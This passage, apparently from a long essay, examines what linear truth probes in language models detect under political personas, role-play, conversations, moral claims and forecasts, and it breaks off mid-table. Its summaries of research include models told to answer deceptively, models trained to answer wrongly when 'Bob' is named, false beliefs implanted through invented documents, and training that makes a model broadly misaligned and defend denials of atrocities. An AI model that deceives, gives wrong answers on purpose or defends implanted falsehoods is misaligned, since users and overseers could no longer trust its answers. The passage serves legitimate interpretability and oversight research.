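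The shift was clearest for conservative moral stances. Depending on the probe, their median score for "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. Liberal moral stances already scored as acceptable with no persona, so the liberal persona could not raise their scores much. The conservative persona moved their scores towards "unacceptable".

The effect of a persona on a statement's score must depend on what the statement says. Switching from the liberal persona to the conservative one lowered the scores of liberal claims and raised those of conservative claims. If the switch had added the same vector v to every activation, every linear score would have changed by the same amount, θ · v.

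GPT-5-mini guessed which side would endorse each item, and nobody checked the guesses against a survey. Wrong guesses would probably shrink the gap between personas rather than create one, because each comparison uses the same statement twice. The main results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, but Kozlowski and colleagues also ran the linear and word probes on seven others, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally appeared by about halfway through the layers. One significant result went in the opposite direction, for conservative factual claims in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B.

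The no-persona scores aren't a neutral baseline either, because they already leaned liberal, as did the model's answers without a persona. Some of that lean may be accuracy, since a few of the topics, such as whether the climate is changing, have settled answers. The items are labeled by partisan leaning, not by whether they are true, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the lean is accuracy and how much is bias.

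### Truth or approval?

Kozlowski and colleagues also measured how personas change the relations between concepts. They placed 9,493 common words on two scales, from liberal to conservative and from good to bad. With no persona, the two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and under the conservative persona the relation reversed (−0.79).

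This suggests that the truth probes may partly detect approval. Words like "valid" and "reliable" express approval as well as truth, so a truth direction could easily overlap with the direction for "good". Like the accidental weight on political leaning in the earlier example, this overlap would do little harm on the training facts. But on a claim about voter fraud, it could raise the score for whichever side the persona favours.

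### Other contexts that move the score

Truth probes also respond to context when there is no persona. Schouten and colleagues put a premise, described as either correct or incorrect, before each conclusion. They tested whether a probe's score for the conclusion depends on that description or on the model's own view of the premise. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" should remove the support for the conclusion if the score depends on the description, but should make no difference if it depends on the model's view.

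A probe's score can depend on whether the text describes a premise as correct. In Llama-2-7B, one logistic-regression probe gave conclusions an average score of 0.50 when they appeared alone, 0.78 when they followed from a premise described as correct, and 0.59 when that premise was described as incorrect. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, probe scores followed the text's assertions more in the chat version than in the base version. For probes trained without premises, though, an unrelated premise often moved the score about as far as the relevant one.

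Context seems to have a larger effect when it contradicts a model's training. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared a model's activations when it was about to support a statement with those when it was about to refute it, and used the difference as the truth direction for that statement. Adding a passage rotated this direction more when the passage conflicted with what the model had learned than when it agreed.

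Conversations can even reverse the scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes-no questions with known answers. For each question they took the probe's score φ for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, and added these up:

margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

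The margin is positive when the probe favours the right answers overall and negative when it favours the wrong ones. After the user said it was "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers, the margin turned negative for other science questions. The margin for a direction fitted to ethical questions also changed sign.

Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the training data, to find a direction that didn't depend on the kind of answer the prompt called for. The new direction still flipped during longer conversations, but only on the subject under discussion. After a conversation in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and called itself a god, the margin was negative for questions about chakras but still positive for questions about general science. The same happened with questions about the model's consciousness after a conversation on that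 subject, though those labels are more debatable because they count denying conscious experience as the factual answer.

### The character's assertion or the model's belief?

These shifts have two main interpretations. The probe may track what the current character would assert, while the model's own assessment stays the same elsewhere in its activations. Or the probe may track the model's belief, which the context may change.

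The wording of the persona prompts favours the first reading. "Respond as an American conservative Republican" specifies what kind of answer to give, not what is true. Kozlowski and colleagues also read the activation at the last token before the reply, where they found that personas had the largest effect. When they averaged over the whole user message and what followed it, the differences between the personas' concepts were about half as large.

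Lampinen and colleagues also prefer a role-play explanation. In one of their scripts, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the factuality scores swung back and forth with the speaker, which would be strange if the scores tracked what the model believed. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as one the model had taken part in. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, perhaps because the model only told the story rather than playing a part in it.

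Deceptive instructions separate a model's answer from the truth, so they can help test which of the two a probe detects. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%, yet linear probes could still predict its answers. They infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. But they fitted separate probes for each kind of instruction. If a model always obeys a deceptive instruction, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one becomes a probe for the other when its labels are swapped. Fitting the probe under honest instructions and applying it unchanged under deceptive ones would be a better test.

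In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. Probes fitted only to Alice prompts usually still identified the right answer in Bob prompts, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

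So a truth probe's verdict doesn't have to match the character's. But some of Bob's mistakes are hard to make without knowing the right answer. In one task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model has to work out the true sum. A conservative persona, however, can reject a claim about climate policy without working out what the model would otherwise have said.

### Does role-play change beliefs?

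Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested models playing historical characters such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with falsehoods on the same topics that he would have rejected. With prompting alone, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time. The probe scored the falsehoods he would have accepted as slightly closer to true than the others, but still on the false side.

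This seems to conflict with the political results. One likely reason is that the question of the aether is settled, while many of the political claims are disputed, so the model may have had weaker views on those claims for the persona to overcome. Another is that Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of the statement rather than immediately before the reply, so they may have picked up less of the character's upcoming answer.

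Some kinds of training had larger effects than prompting did. In the table, the score shift is on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary falsehoods and 1 is the average for ordinary truths. The last two columns show how often the model defended a false claim when challenged and how often it relied on the claim in later reasoning.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Score shift | Defended | Relied on |
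|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training from a written account of the person's worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice that makes the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows use historical beliefs, while the score shift in the third is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the second and third kinds of training led models to defend falsehoods about equally often, although probe scores moved more than twice as far with the third. Neither behaviour nor a probe score alone seems enough to measure belief.

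The second reading is more convincing when training on documents has changed the model. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, each on one of four accounts of why people use AI assistants: to help others, to exploit others, to advance themselves legitimately or simply to finish a task. They then applied a truth direction from the original model, fitted to statements about cities and Spanish translations, to each copy. The direction scored the account that the copy had been trained on as more true than the other three.

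No prompt asked these copies to play a character, and the new account affected other judgments. The copies trained on the exploitative account attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. The copies' estimates of users' motives still differed after a message told them that their training had included false information. This looks much more like a changed belief than a performance, although the training could also have made the model more suspicious in general.

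### Why a challenge is an imperfect test

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept false facts, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, either with a highly persuasive prompt or by training the model on invented documents. With both methods, an ordinary truth probe scored most of the false facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. When the researchers told the model to ignore what it had been taught and say what it actually believed, the prompted model often dropped the false fact, while the model trained on documents mostly kept it.

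So a flipped probe score doesn't show that a belief is deep, nor does the collapse under challenge show that the model never believed the claim. Someone who believed a false briefing would also change their mind on hearing that it was false. Before the challenge, the prompted model had used the false facts in practical tasks and estimates, as a believer would. A challenge is therefore better at distinguishing firm beliefs from weak ones than belief from pretence.

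A "Jacobian lens", which translates a middle-layer activation into the words it makes more likely, may also help in reading the activations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used one to count words such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. After training on documents about many invented facts, the model treated a new false fact in the prompt much like a true one. When the original model went along with a false fact, it nearly always said that the fact came from the prompt.

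That suggests the original model was only going along with the prompt. However, Sutradhar and Roger measured the original model on text the trained model had written, because the original didn't reliably write as if the fact were true. The words for falsity may have appeared partly because the original was processing sentences it would not have written.

### What would separate the two readings?

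Nobody seems to have run these tests of belief on the political personas. A good first step would be to give the model characters whose public statements differ from their private views. For example, suppose the model with no persona rejects the claim that massive fraud occurred in the 2020 US election. A prompt could describe a party spokesman who repeats the claim in public but privately doubts it, or one who denies it in public but privately believes it.

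| Character | Score if the probe tracks the assertion | Score if it tracks the character's belief | Score if it tracks the model's original belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts fraud and believes it | high | high | low |
| Asserts fraud but doubts it | high | low | low |
| Denies fraud but believes it happened | low | high | low |
| Denies fraud and doubts it happened | low | low | low |

Even if the scores matched the middle column, the model might be representing the character's belief without sharing it, as a novelist does. One way to test this would be to keep the persona in the prompt but reward the model for accuracy on a task where staying in character doesn't help, such as estimating how many fraudulent ballots a full audit would find. If the model's estimate followed the persona, that would be evidence that its belief had changed. If the estimate matched the one it gives without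 the persona while the probe score stayed high, the probe would be tracking the character's belief rather than the model's.

Researchers could also look for a probe that isn't affected by personas. They could train it under many personas on settled facts that some of those personas would deny, then test it with new personas and new facts. If it worked, the model would still have its own assessment, which the first probe had missed. If no probe at any layer worked, the case that the persona had changed the model's belief would be stronger.

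The evidence on whether such a probe exists is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues made a direction robust to opposite day, but it still flipped in other conversations. Slocum and colleagues had more success training new probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, missing mainly plausible claims about news events that the model had learned from documents. But Slocum and colleagues warn that a model might represent an implanted fact differently for reasons unrelated to disbelief, such as unusual wording in the invented documents.

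## What do probes detect in moral and other value-laden claims?

A political persona can change a probe's score for a moral stance as well as for a factual claim. We can at least ask which score is right for a factual claim, but "Eating meat is wrong" may have no right score, because philosophers disagree about whether moral sentences can be true or false.

### Are moral claims truth-apt?

The table lists five positions and what each implies for a probe. Minimalism is a general theory of truth, so it is compatible with several of the others.

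| Position | Right score for "Eating meat is wrong" | What a moral "truth" score could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 1 or 0 | a moral fact, or the model's degree of belief in it |
| Error theory | 0 | truth according to ordinary morality, at best |
| Expressivism | none | approval or disapproval |
| Relativism | depends on the moral code | fit with whichever code the prompt or the training supplies |
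| Minimalism | 1 if eating meat is wrong, 0 if it isn't | acceptance of the claim |

Realists accept cognitivism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* defines as the view that moral judgments are cognitive states like ordinary beliefs. They also hold that some of these beliefs are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view, the claim about meat has an answer, as a precise version of the claim about the minimum wage does, though perhaps nobody knows it.

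Error theorists agree that people use moral claims to describe facts, but think there are no moral facts. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that ordinary moral claims are therefore false. The theory doesn't imply that everything is permissible, because on its usual version "Eating meat is morally permissible" is false too, as is "Eating meat is morally wrong". A probe built to this standard would give both sentences a score of 0. An error theorist could still interpret an ordinary moral probe's score as measuring whether a claim is true according to common morality, just as "Peter Pan can fly" is true according to the story.

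Expressivists also deny that there are moral facts, but they don't conclude that moral claims are false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists think that people use moral sentences to express attitudes, and that these sentences can't be true or false in any substantial sense. On some early versions of the view, moral sentences express the speaker's emotions, and on others they serve to arouse emotions in the audience (*What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, 2008).

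The Frege-Geach problem, which the philosopher Peter Geach raised in the 1960s using a point from Gottlob Frege, is the standard objection to expressivism. Consider this argument:

1. Eating meat is wrong.
2. If eating meat is wrong, then buying meat is wrong.
3. Therefore, buying meat is wrong.

A committed meat-eater can accept the second premise without disapproving of anything, so "eating meat is wrong" doesn't express disapproval there. But the argument is valid only if those words mean the same thing in both premises. Simon Blackburn once answered that the second premise expresses disapproval of condemning eating meat without also condemning buying it. Critics reply that someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion is contradicting themselves, whereas Blackburn's account implies only that their attitudes are objectionable.

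The argument also suggests a test for probes. If a probe scores both premises at 0.9 and its scores behave like probabilities, it should give the conclusion at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A probe that only detects disapproval in the text need not follow this rule. It might react strongly to the first premise and hardly at all to the second.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes another puzzle, about negation. Not thinking that eating meat is wrong is different from thinking that it is not wrong, since someone who has never considered the question does only the first. But if thinking it wrong is just disapproving of it, the only obvious description of both states is that the person doesn't disapprove. A probe that measures disapproval along a single axis has the same difficulty, because a low score could mean that the model represents eating meat as permissible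 or that it represents no moral judgment about it.

Relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to a moral code. "Eating meat is wrong" is true under a strict vegetarian code and false under many others, so we can't interpret a probe's score for it without knowing which code the score refers to. A relativist needn't see it as a malfunction when a persona changes the score, because a persona is one way of supplying a code.

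For a minimalist about truth, "It is true that stealing is wrong" adds nothing to "Stealing is wrong". Moral claims can then be true in the same undemanding sense as any other claim, and even an expressivist can call them true. This makes it easy to say that a probe detects moral truth, but it doesn't help anyone train such a probe. Labelling "Stealing is wrong" as true amounts to saying that stealing is wrong, so anyone who labels a moral dataset has to take a position on every item in it.

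### Taste and faultless disagreement

Relativism is most attractive for matters of taste. Suppose Anna says liquorice is tasty and Ben says it isn't. They seem to disagree, yet neither seems to have made a mistake, which the philosopher Max Kölbel called faultless disagreement. If "tasty" just meant "tasty to me", both could be right, but they wouldn't be disagreeing.

Peter Lasersohn proposed in 2005 that Anna and Ben are talking about the same claim, whose truth is relative to a judge. In MacFarlane's version, its truth depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing it. On this view, if Anna later stops liking liquorice, she should say that her earlier claim was false, even though it was proper to make at the time. Critics doubt that such disagreement is faultless, since Anna must still think that what Ben says is false.

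A language model has never tasted liquorice, so if a probe gave "Liquorice is tasty" a score of 0.7, that would probably be because texts praise liquorice more often than they complain about it. A better test would specify whose taste the claim is about, for example by telling the model that the speaker hates liquorice, and check whether the score changes.

### Claims that mix fact and value

Many claims in social science and medicine look purely factual but depend on a value judgment. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls them mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. One example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a favourable balance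 of emotions, as satisfaction with life or as good functioning, and choosing between these measures is partly a judgment about what makes a life go well.

Suppose a study finds that people who move further from work are in a worse mood each day but just as satisfied with their lives, because they have bigger homes. A model that has read the study is 90% confident in each finding. Its degree of belief that long commutes lower well-being should be 0.9 if well-being is mood and 0.1 if it is life satisfaction. If the model gives the two definitions equal weight, the result is

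½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

Even if a larger study raised its confidence in both findings to 99%, the answer would still be ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.5. The remaining uncertainty is about values, so more data on commuters would not reduce it.

The word "cruel" in "This policy is cruel" both describes and evaluates, as Alexandrova's mixed claims do, though the sentence falls outside her definition because it isn't a causal or statistical hypothesis. Philosophers call such words thick, unlike thin words such as "good" and "right". The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could separate the description from the evaluation. On his view, they can estimate how far a policy has the features people associate with cruelty, such as severe and avoidable suffering, without appraising the policy, which would mean endorsing that standard of cruelty. A researcher could likewise replace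 the mixed claim about commuting with a claim about daily mood, which a probe could handle like any other factual claim.

Alexandrova opposes removing mixed claims from science and proposes rules for using them. One is to check whether a claim holds under each of the competing value judgments. This would also be a good rule for labelling training data. If unemployment lowers well-being on all three measures, a researcher can label that claim true without choosing among them. The claim about commuting in the example fails this check, so it needs a more specific wording or no label.

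### Confident scores for normative claims

Canavan and colleagues' methods mostly tracked political leaning on fact-checked statements. They also tested the methods on purely normative claims, mixing correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems with typical liberal and conservative claims, such as that the right to bear arms should be recognised as part of personal liberty. They used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to write a question for each political claim to answer and to edit the claims so that none could be objectively labelled correct or incorrect.

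They wanted each method to give correct maths solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores and political claims something in between. They used Llama 3.1 70B and the same kinds of prompts and probes as before, without labels for this mixture. Some of these methods distinguished correct from incorrect maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. None was much less confident about the political claims than about the maths.

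They measured this using the spread of the scores. Let G be a method's scores on the maths solutions and P its scores on the political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets of scores, and the numerator is the part of that variance that comes from variation within the maths scores. Suppose a method gives every correct solution a score of 2 and every incorrect one −2, with equal numbers of each. Then Var(G) is 4 and μ_G is 0.

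| Scores on the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| all 0 | 1 |
| half 2 and half −2 | 0.5 |
| all 2 | 0.67 |
| all 10 | 0.07 |

Every method without labels for the mixture had a relative confidence below 0.6. If the two averages are equal, the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the maths scores. But the measure is imperfect. A method that calls every political claim true, as confidently as it calls correct solutions true, would get 0.67 (third row), which is higher than any tested method. The measure also doesn't depend on which claims received the high scores, so it doesn't show whether a method favoured liberal or conservative ones.

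CCS went wrong by mainly separating maths from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths well but was overconfident about the politics. Bootstrapped prompting isn't a probe, so overconfidence isn't confined to probes. Some overconfidence is unsurprising, since the CCS loss favours extreme scores and comparisons of numbers give a probe no information about how to score a claim about gun rights.

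For comparison, Canavan and colleagues trained a supervised probe on the correct labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for the political claims. With that target, the loss for a score of p is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.20 at p = 0.9 or 0.1, so training pulls the political scores towards the middle. This probe served as a ceiling, and it did what the other methods were supposed to do. The activations therefore contain enough information to handle the two kinds of text differently. But the probe could have succeeded by recognising politics, since it never had to tell a normative political claim from a factual one. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the large difference between the datasets let some methods sort examples by source. Adding factual claims about gun laws, with labels of 1 and 0, would make a fairer test.

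### Is 0.5 a neutral target?

A target of 0.5 conflicts with most of the positions in the first table, even though it looks neutral. A realist thinks the right target is 1 or 0, an error theorist thinks it is 0, and an expressivist would prefer a third class to any number on a scale from false to true. A realist could accept 0.5 as a degree of belief, but only for claims where the arguments are evenly balanced.

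A label of 0.5 can't be right for every normative claim. "Slavery was wrong" is as normative as any claim about gun rights, and a probe that gave it 0.5 would be useless or worse. Ying and colleagues labeled uncontroversial verdicts of this kind true or false. But if one normative claim gets 1 and another gets 0.5, the difference must come from how much people disagree, so the label measures controversy. A researcher in 1800 might then have given the claim about slavery 0.5.

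The targets also break the rules of probability. For example, a probe might be given three claims: that the top rate of income tax should rise, that it should fall and that it should stay the same. At most one can be correct, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but three targets of 0.5 add up to 1.5. Canavan and colleagues seem to have intended 0.5 as a signal that the probe should abstain, which is sensible. A separate "abstain" output would give the same signal without looking like a probability.

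### Moral topics

A probe may also be detecting what a moral text is about. According to moral foundations theory, human morality draws on a few distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Several studies look for directions that correspond to these concerns.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found directions for these five concerns in 14 models by taking mean differences over about 200 short scenarios per concern. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. In the seven models trained only to predict text, every direction separated posts about its concern from other posts with an AUROC above 0.55. That threshold is low, especially as they used the best layer for each direction, but the result suggests that the directions don't depend on later training as an assistant.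 In 68 of 70 cases, adding a direction to a model's activations also changed its answers to a questionnaire about moral values, roughly in proportion to the amount added.

These directions separate claims by moral topic, not by whether they are right. "Hitting a child is wrong" and "Hitting a child is fine" are both about care, so both could score high on the care direction.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes, one for each moral concern with liberty as the sixth, to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones on similar subjects. In a small model, OLMo-2 1B, the probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral directions, for features such as tense and sentiment. This suggests that the moral directions share a component. That component may not be moral, since moral sentences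 also tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson didn't control for emotion. The average cosine also depends on which neutral sentences are used. When non-moral probes all used the same neutral set, it was 0.53.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, so care conflicts with authority. He measured how much of each dilemma probe's direction lay in the plane formed by the directions for its two concerns. The average was 12%, compared with 4% for planes formed by unrelated concerns. He concludes that the model represents the moral tension and not a judgment that resolves it. But the probes only had to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they would have worked equally well whether or not the model represented such a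 judgment.

### Moral judgment and judgment in general

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines whether the parts of a model that produce moral verdicts are specifically moral. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component that affects the answer might respond to the moral content, to any judgment of conduct, whether moral or not, or only to the word "morally".

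To tell these apart, they wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child" and "Mocking a crying child". Other pairs involved etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence, aesthetics or evidence, and some were purely descriptive. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. In each of 14 models, the researchers had already used other moral sentences to find the ten attention heads that most affected moral answers.

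For each new pair, they ran the model on the worse phrase, copied in one head's output from the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved from words like "wrong" towards words like "acceptable". They divided each head's effect by the total for all heads to get its share. If the ten heads were specific to morality, they should have a larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about etiquette, prudence and so on. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

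On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing the heads reduced the difference between the scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. But the heads also respond when nobody has acted well or badly. Without the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the score difference for winning or losing a raffle as for non-moral conduct. Much of what looks moral inside a model may be a general representation of good and bad. The raffle result is relevant to the emotional control missing from Reblitz-Richardson's study, though it comes from different models and components.

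The mean-difference direction between better and worse phrases was similar for moral pairs and other normative pairs, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 between the two directions. A probe for moral acceptability built this way would therefore probably also score a polite guest above a rude one.

In one search for moral features using sparse autoencoders, most of the features found responded to the word "morally". They reacted to the nonsensical "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a real moral phrase. So anyone who reads a probe at the end of a prompt should check whether its score comes from the last word.

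The models can still tell morality from etiquette, but the distinction has little effect on their verdicts, at least for short phrases and models of up to 14 billion parameters. When asked to complete "is a matter of", each of the 14 models chose the same standard as the raters for 81% to 92% of the prompts. In seven of the eight models that Liga and colleagues tested further, removing a direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts less or not at all.

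### When should a moral score change?

Most moral philosophers, despite their other disagreements, accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Rewording the description of a case doesn't change the case, so it shouldn't change the moral score a probe gives it. This is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence checks.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) ran this test in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, using separate probes trained on the five parts of ETHICS, which cover deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and common sense. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. But when they paraphrased the test scenarios, the new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones. They concluded that the probes partly depend on the benchmark's wording. Adding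 the probe directions to the model's activations also changed whether it preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate.

The probes also transferred unevenly. A deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue, while a common-sense probe was 51% accurate on justice, which is close to guessing, but the probes' predictions remained confident. Xu and colleagues argue that this rules out a single dimension of good and bad, but the uneven transfer could also come from differences between the tasks in ETHICS. The virtue items, for example, test whether a trait fits a person's behaviour, and the utilitarian ones test which of two situations is more pleasant. A model could have one general direction for good and bad, as the results of Liga and colleagues suggest, and a probe trained on one of these tasks might still fail on another.

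They also measured conflict between the deontology and utilitarianism probes:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two scores and c = 2|p − 0.5| is each probe's confidence. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give only 0.04. In three models, answers varied more when the conflict was high, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36. Xu and colleagues point out that harder scenarios could cause both the conflict and the variation. If so, the score would be detecting difficulty and not a clash between two ethical theories.

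A moral score should sometimes change when the facts of the case change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered moral dilemmas by stating the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the person affected a relative or friend. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more likely to favor breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

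We need an ethical theory to say which of these changes were mistakes. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, while a strict utilitarian would say a relative's life counts the same as anyone else's. The other two changes were meant to make the outcomes more prominent without altering them, so arguably they shouldn't affect the verdict, though a reader might reasonably take vivid screams as a sign of worse suffering.

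People's judgments also shifted. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, support for breaking the rule rose by 12 points when the dilemma involved someone close, by 11 when it described suffering vividly and by 8 when it stated the benefits, but most models' answers shifted most when the benefits were stated. Sauter and Schirmer measured the models' answers, and the same scenarios could also test what a probe tracks. If it tracks human opinion, its output should shift in the same pattern as the survey responses, whereas it should hardly shift if the probe tracks the verdict of an impartial theory.

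### Approval, consensus or moral truth?

To answer this, we first have to separate probes that score actions from probes that score claims about actions. The morality probes of Kozlowski and colleagues score actions, so a high score means that an action is acceptable. A truth probe should instead give "Mocking a crying child is wrong" a high score because the claim is true, although the action is bad. Four sentences are enough to tell the two apart:

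| Claim | Score if the probe detects approval of the action | Score if it detects a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting a crying child is right | high | high |
| Comforting a crying child is wrong | high | low |
| Mocking a crying child is right | low | low |
| Mocking a crying child is wrong | low | high |

The evidence best supports the view that probes that score actions detect approval. The direction found from moral pairs is close to the one found from other norms, and the attention heads behind moral verdicts also respond to good and bad luck. Ying and colleagues trained probes on replies such as "This is wrong". If each kind of reply follows both good and bad actions, these probes must detect more than approval, because detecting a bad action isn't enough to get the labels right.

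Those probes might still be detecting consensus, because their labels came from judgments that almost everyone shares. Separating approval from consensus is easier than separating either from moral truth. A researcher could find moral claims that a model consistently accepts but most people in surveys reject, and check whether the probe's output matches the model's answers or the survey's. To separate consensus from truth, the researcher would need labelled examples of moral claims on which most people are mistaken. A vegan and a hunter would list different examples, and a probe trained on either list would be fitted to the moral views of the person who wrote it.

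Coherence tests avoid this problem. A researcher could check that a probe's scores stay stable under paraphrase, follow the rule for conditionals and change with relevant facts, so that "Eating oysters is wrong" scores lower when the prompt establishes that oysters feel nothing. No published probe has passed such tests on disputed moral claims. If one did, a realist might take it as modest evidence that the model was tracking moral facts. An expressivist could reply that a consistent and well-informed set of attitudes would produce the same scores.

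## What does a probe measure when the claim is a forecast?

When researchers trained probes on AI forecasters in 2026, the scores measured how likely the model's own answer was to turn out right. That is different from whether the event will happen, or how likely it is on the present evidence. Labelling a forecast before the event also requires deciding what the right label is, and philosophers have disagreed about that for more than two thousand years.

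### Is a forecast already true or false?

Philosophers call a claim like "At least 1 mm of rain will fall in Riga on 1 June 2030" a future contingent, because the event may or may not happen. Aristotle, in *De Interpretatione 9*, discussed the claim that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. It seems that the battle must happen if the claim is already true, and can't happen if the claim is already false. So if every claim about the future is already true or false, nothing happens by chance and there is no point in deliberating. Aristotle thought this absurd, since even a cloak that will in fact wear out could still be cut up first.

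It isn't obvious why a claim's being true already should make the event unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* sets out an argument for this step that the logician Richard of Lavenham discussed in about 1380. Applied to Riga, it goes like this:

1. Suppose it will rain on that day.
2. Then it was already true yesterday that it would rain.
3. Nobody can change the past, so nobody can now change what was true yesterday.
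4. Therefore, nothing can now prevent the rain.

The same reasoning shows that if the day will be dry, nothing can now make it rain.

On a common reading, Aristotle held that the forecast is neither true nor false yet, although "It will rain or it won't" is true. In the 1920s, Jan Łukasiewicz proposed giving such forecasts a third truth value, "indeterminate". Under his rules, an "or" sentence with two indeterminate halves is itself indeterminate, so "It will rain in Riga or it won't" is indeterminate even though it can't turn out wrong. Changing the rules or adding more values doesn't help, for the same reason as with Fine's pink and red blob. In *Future Contingents and Relative Truth* (2003), MacFarlane points out that "It will rain in Riga or it won't rain in Rome" also has two indeterminate halves, yet it could turn out wrong.

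In 1970, Richmond Thomason avoided this problem with supervaluations, the method that Fine later applied to vague words. A forecast is true if it comes true in every future that is still possible, false if it comes true in none of them, and otherwise neither. "It will rain or it won't" is true because it holds in every possible future. But if it does rain, we will want to say that the forecast was true, even though a dry future was still possible at the time of the forecast. Thomason (2007), in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic*, suggested that when we look back from 2 June 2030, we should count only the futures that pass through that moment. All of these include the rain, so "It was true that it would rain" is true.

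William of Ockham held that a forecast is true or false now, even though events could turn out otherwise. On this view, one of the possible futures is the actual one, and we have to wait to find out which. An Ockhamist rejects the third step of Lavenham's argument, because what was true yesterday about 2030 depends on what happens in 2030. MacFarlane objects that if one future is already marked out as the actual one, the others aren't really possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives an example that favours Ockham. Someone who bets on a horse and hears "It will win" may hope that this is true without hoping that the win is unavoidable.

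Arthur Prior, who founded the modern logic of time, preferred a view he traced to Charles Sanders Peirce. On this view, "It will rain" means that rain is now unavoidable, so "It will rain" and "It won't rain" are both false if either outcome is still possible.

MacFarlane himself holds that the truth of a forecast depends on when someone assesses it. The forecast about Riga is neither true nor false when assessed today. When assessed on 2 June 2030, it is true if it rained and false if it didn't. Besson and Hattiangadi (2019), in *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation*, argue that this view is self-refuting, even granting all the assumptions MacFarlane uses to set up the puzzle.

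| View | "It will rain", when made | "It will rain or it won't", when made | The forecast in hindsight, if it rains |
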